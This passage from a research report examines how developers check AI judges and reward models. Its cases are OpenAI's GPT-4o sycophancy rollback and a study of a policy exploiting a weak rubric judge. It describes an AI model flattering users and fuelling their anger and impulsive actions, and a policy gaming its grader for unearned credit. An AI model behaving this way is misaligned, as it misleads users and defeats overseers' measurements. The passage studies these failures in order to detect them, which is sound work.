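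Combining the people's verdicts with Sonnet's afterwards is also difficult. A perfect rule for choosing between them would have been right 78.0 percent of the time, but across 260 configurations, even the rules that did best on the test data averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. A developer can instead look more closely at cases where the two disagree, which doesn't require knowing in advance who is right.

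### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, overruling the part of its review that had picked up a real problem. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the problem worse. The company's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

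This episode is more informative about how a company weighs conflicting checks than about how a policy exploits a small judge. OpenAI combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and did not disclose the size or design of any judge.

Before OpenAI released the model, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though some were more concerned about tone and style. Sycophancy was not on the testers' list of things to test, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the model because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

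The user trial was not fully independent of the reward, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. A model that had learned to win users' approval would be expected to do well in such a trial. The expert testers' impressions were vague, but they were not part of the reward.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block releases over behaviour problems such as hallucination and deception, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try a model early. The two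 accounts contain no evidence of how well these measures worked.

### Panels of models

Human audits are too slow to run every few dozen training steps, so developers also use panels of gold judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* is the most detailed test of this approach. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions against judges that marked rubric criteria as met or unmet. The weak training judge was GPT-4o-mini, whose size is undisclosed, and the strong one was gpt-oss-120b. The gold panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

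Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit since the previous check. They calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members rejected / weight of all new credits.

With the weak judge, this rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. HealthBench scores supported the panel's verdict. The weak-judge policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong-judge policy kept improving.

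Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it implied something it should have stated, or when it was on the right topic but missed the specific point. Human auditors could check for these three patterns.

All these figures concern errors in applying the rubric. To measure the effect of gaps in the rubric itself, the researchers asked the same panel to compare answers with and without the rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

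The rubrics probably contributed to this. About 90 percent of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Nobody retrained the policy with a better-balanced rubric, so the link is only a correlation. Even so, a panel should also compare whole answers without the rubric, because a panel that only re-marked the same criteria would have approved this policy.

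Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how probable those answers were for the same policy with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it.

A gap close to zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it were given the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't indicate that peak. However, the gap depends on the rubric, so it presumably can't detect what the rubric omits. Each configuration also had only one training run.

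A cheaper check uses one stronger judge from a different model family. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs this check every 20 steps and records the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. Either method can be used between human audits, but neither can replace them. As the ensemble trials showed, models from different developers often accept the same convincing errors, and keeping their verdicts out of the reward does not prevent this.

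Human reviewers and panels of model judges can agree on ordinary improvements. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a majority of four model judges preferred the trained policy in 63.3 percent of blind comparisons and the untrained one in 13.3 percent. Human reviewers preferred the trained policy in 50.7 percent and the untrained one in 8.7 percent. If a tie counts as half a win, the trained policy's win rate was 75 percent with the model judges and 71 percent with the human reviewers, so the two groups differed mainly in how often they declared a tie. The reviewers were not experts and the sample was small.

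### Agreement that disappears outside the tuning set

Model auditors need a held-out check too. Wahi's September 2026 paper describes tuning the instructions of a judge that rated code quality. With the tuned instructions, the judge gave the same score as senior engineers 80 percent of the time on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54.

The full set appears to include the tuning cases, so the drop on unfamiliar cases was probably larger. If the judge matched 12 of the 15 tuning directories, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 percent.

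The drop in agreement could have causes other than overfitting. Engineers scored only the 15 tuning directories, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39, so some of the disagreement may come from errors in the model's labels. Chance could also explain much of the drop, because matching 12 of 15 cases is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 52 to 96 percent. The judge was a large commercial model working from written instructions, so the result doesn't show how much agreement would drop with a small, specially trained judge.

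Still, a developer who had seen only the first figure would have trusted this judge far too much. A better test would have had engineers score a few dozen more directories not used in the tuning. With 100 such cases, the margin of error would be at most about 10 percentage points.
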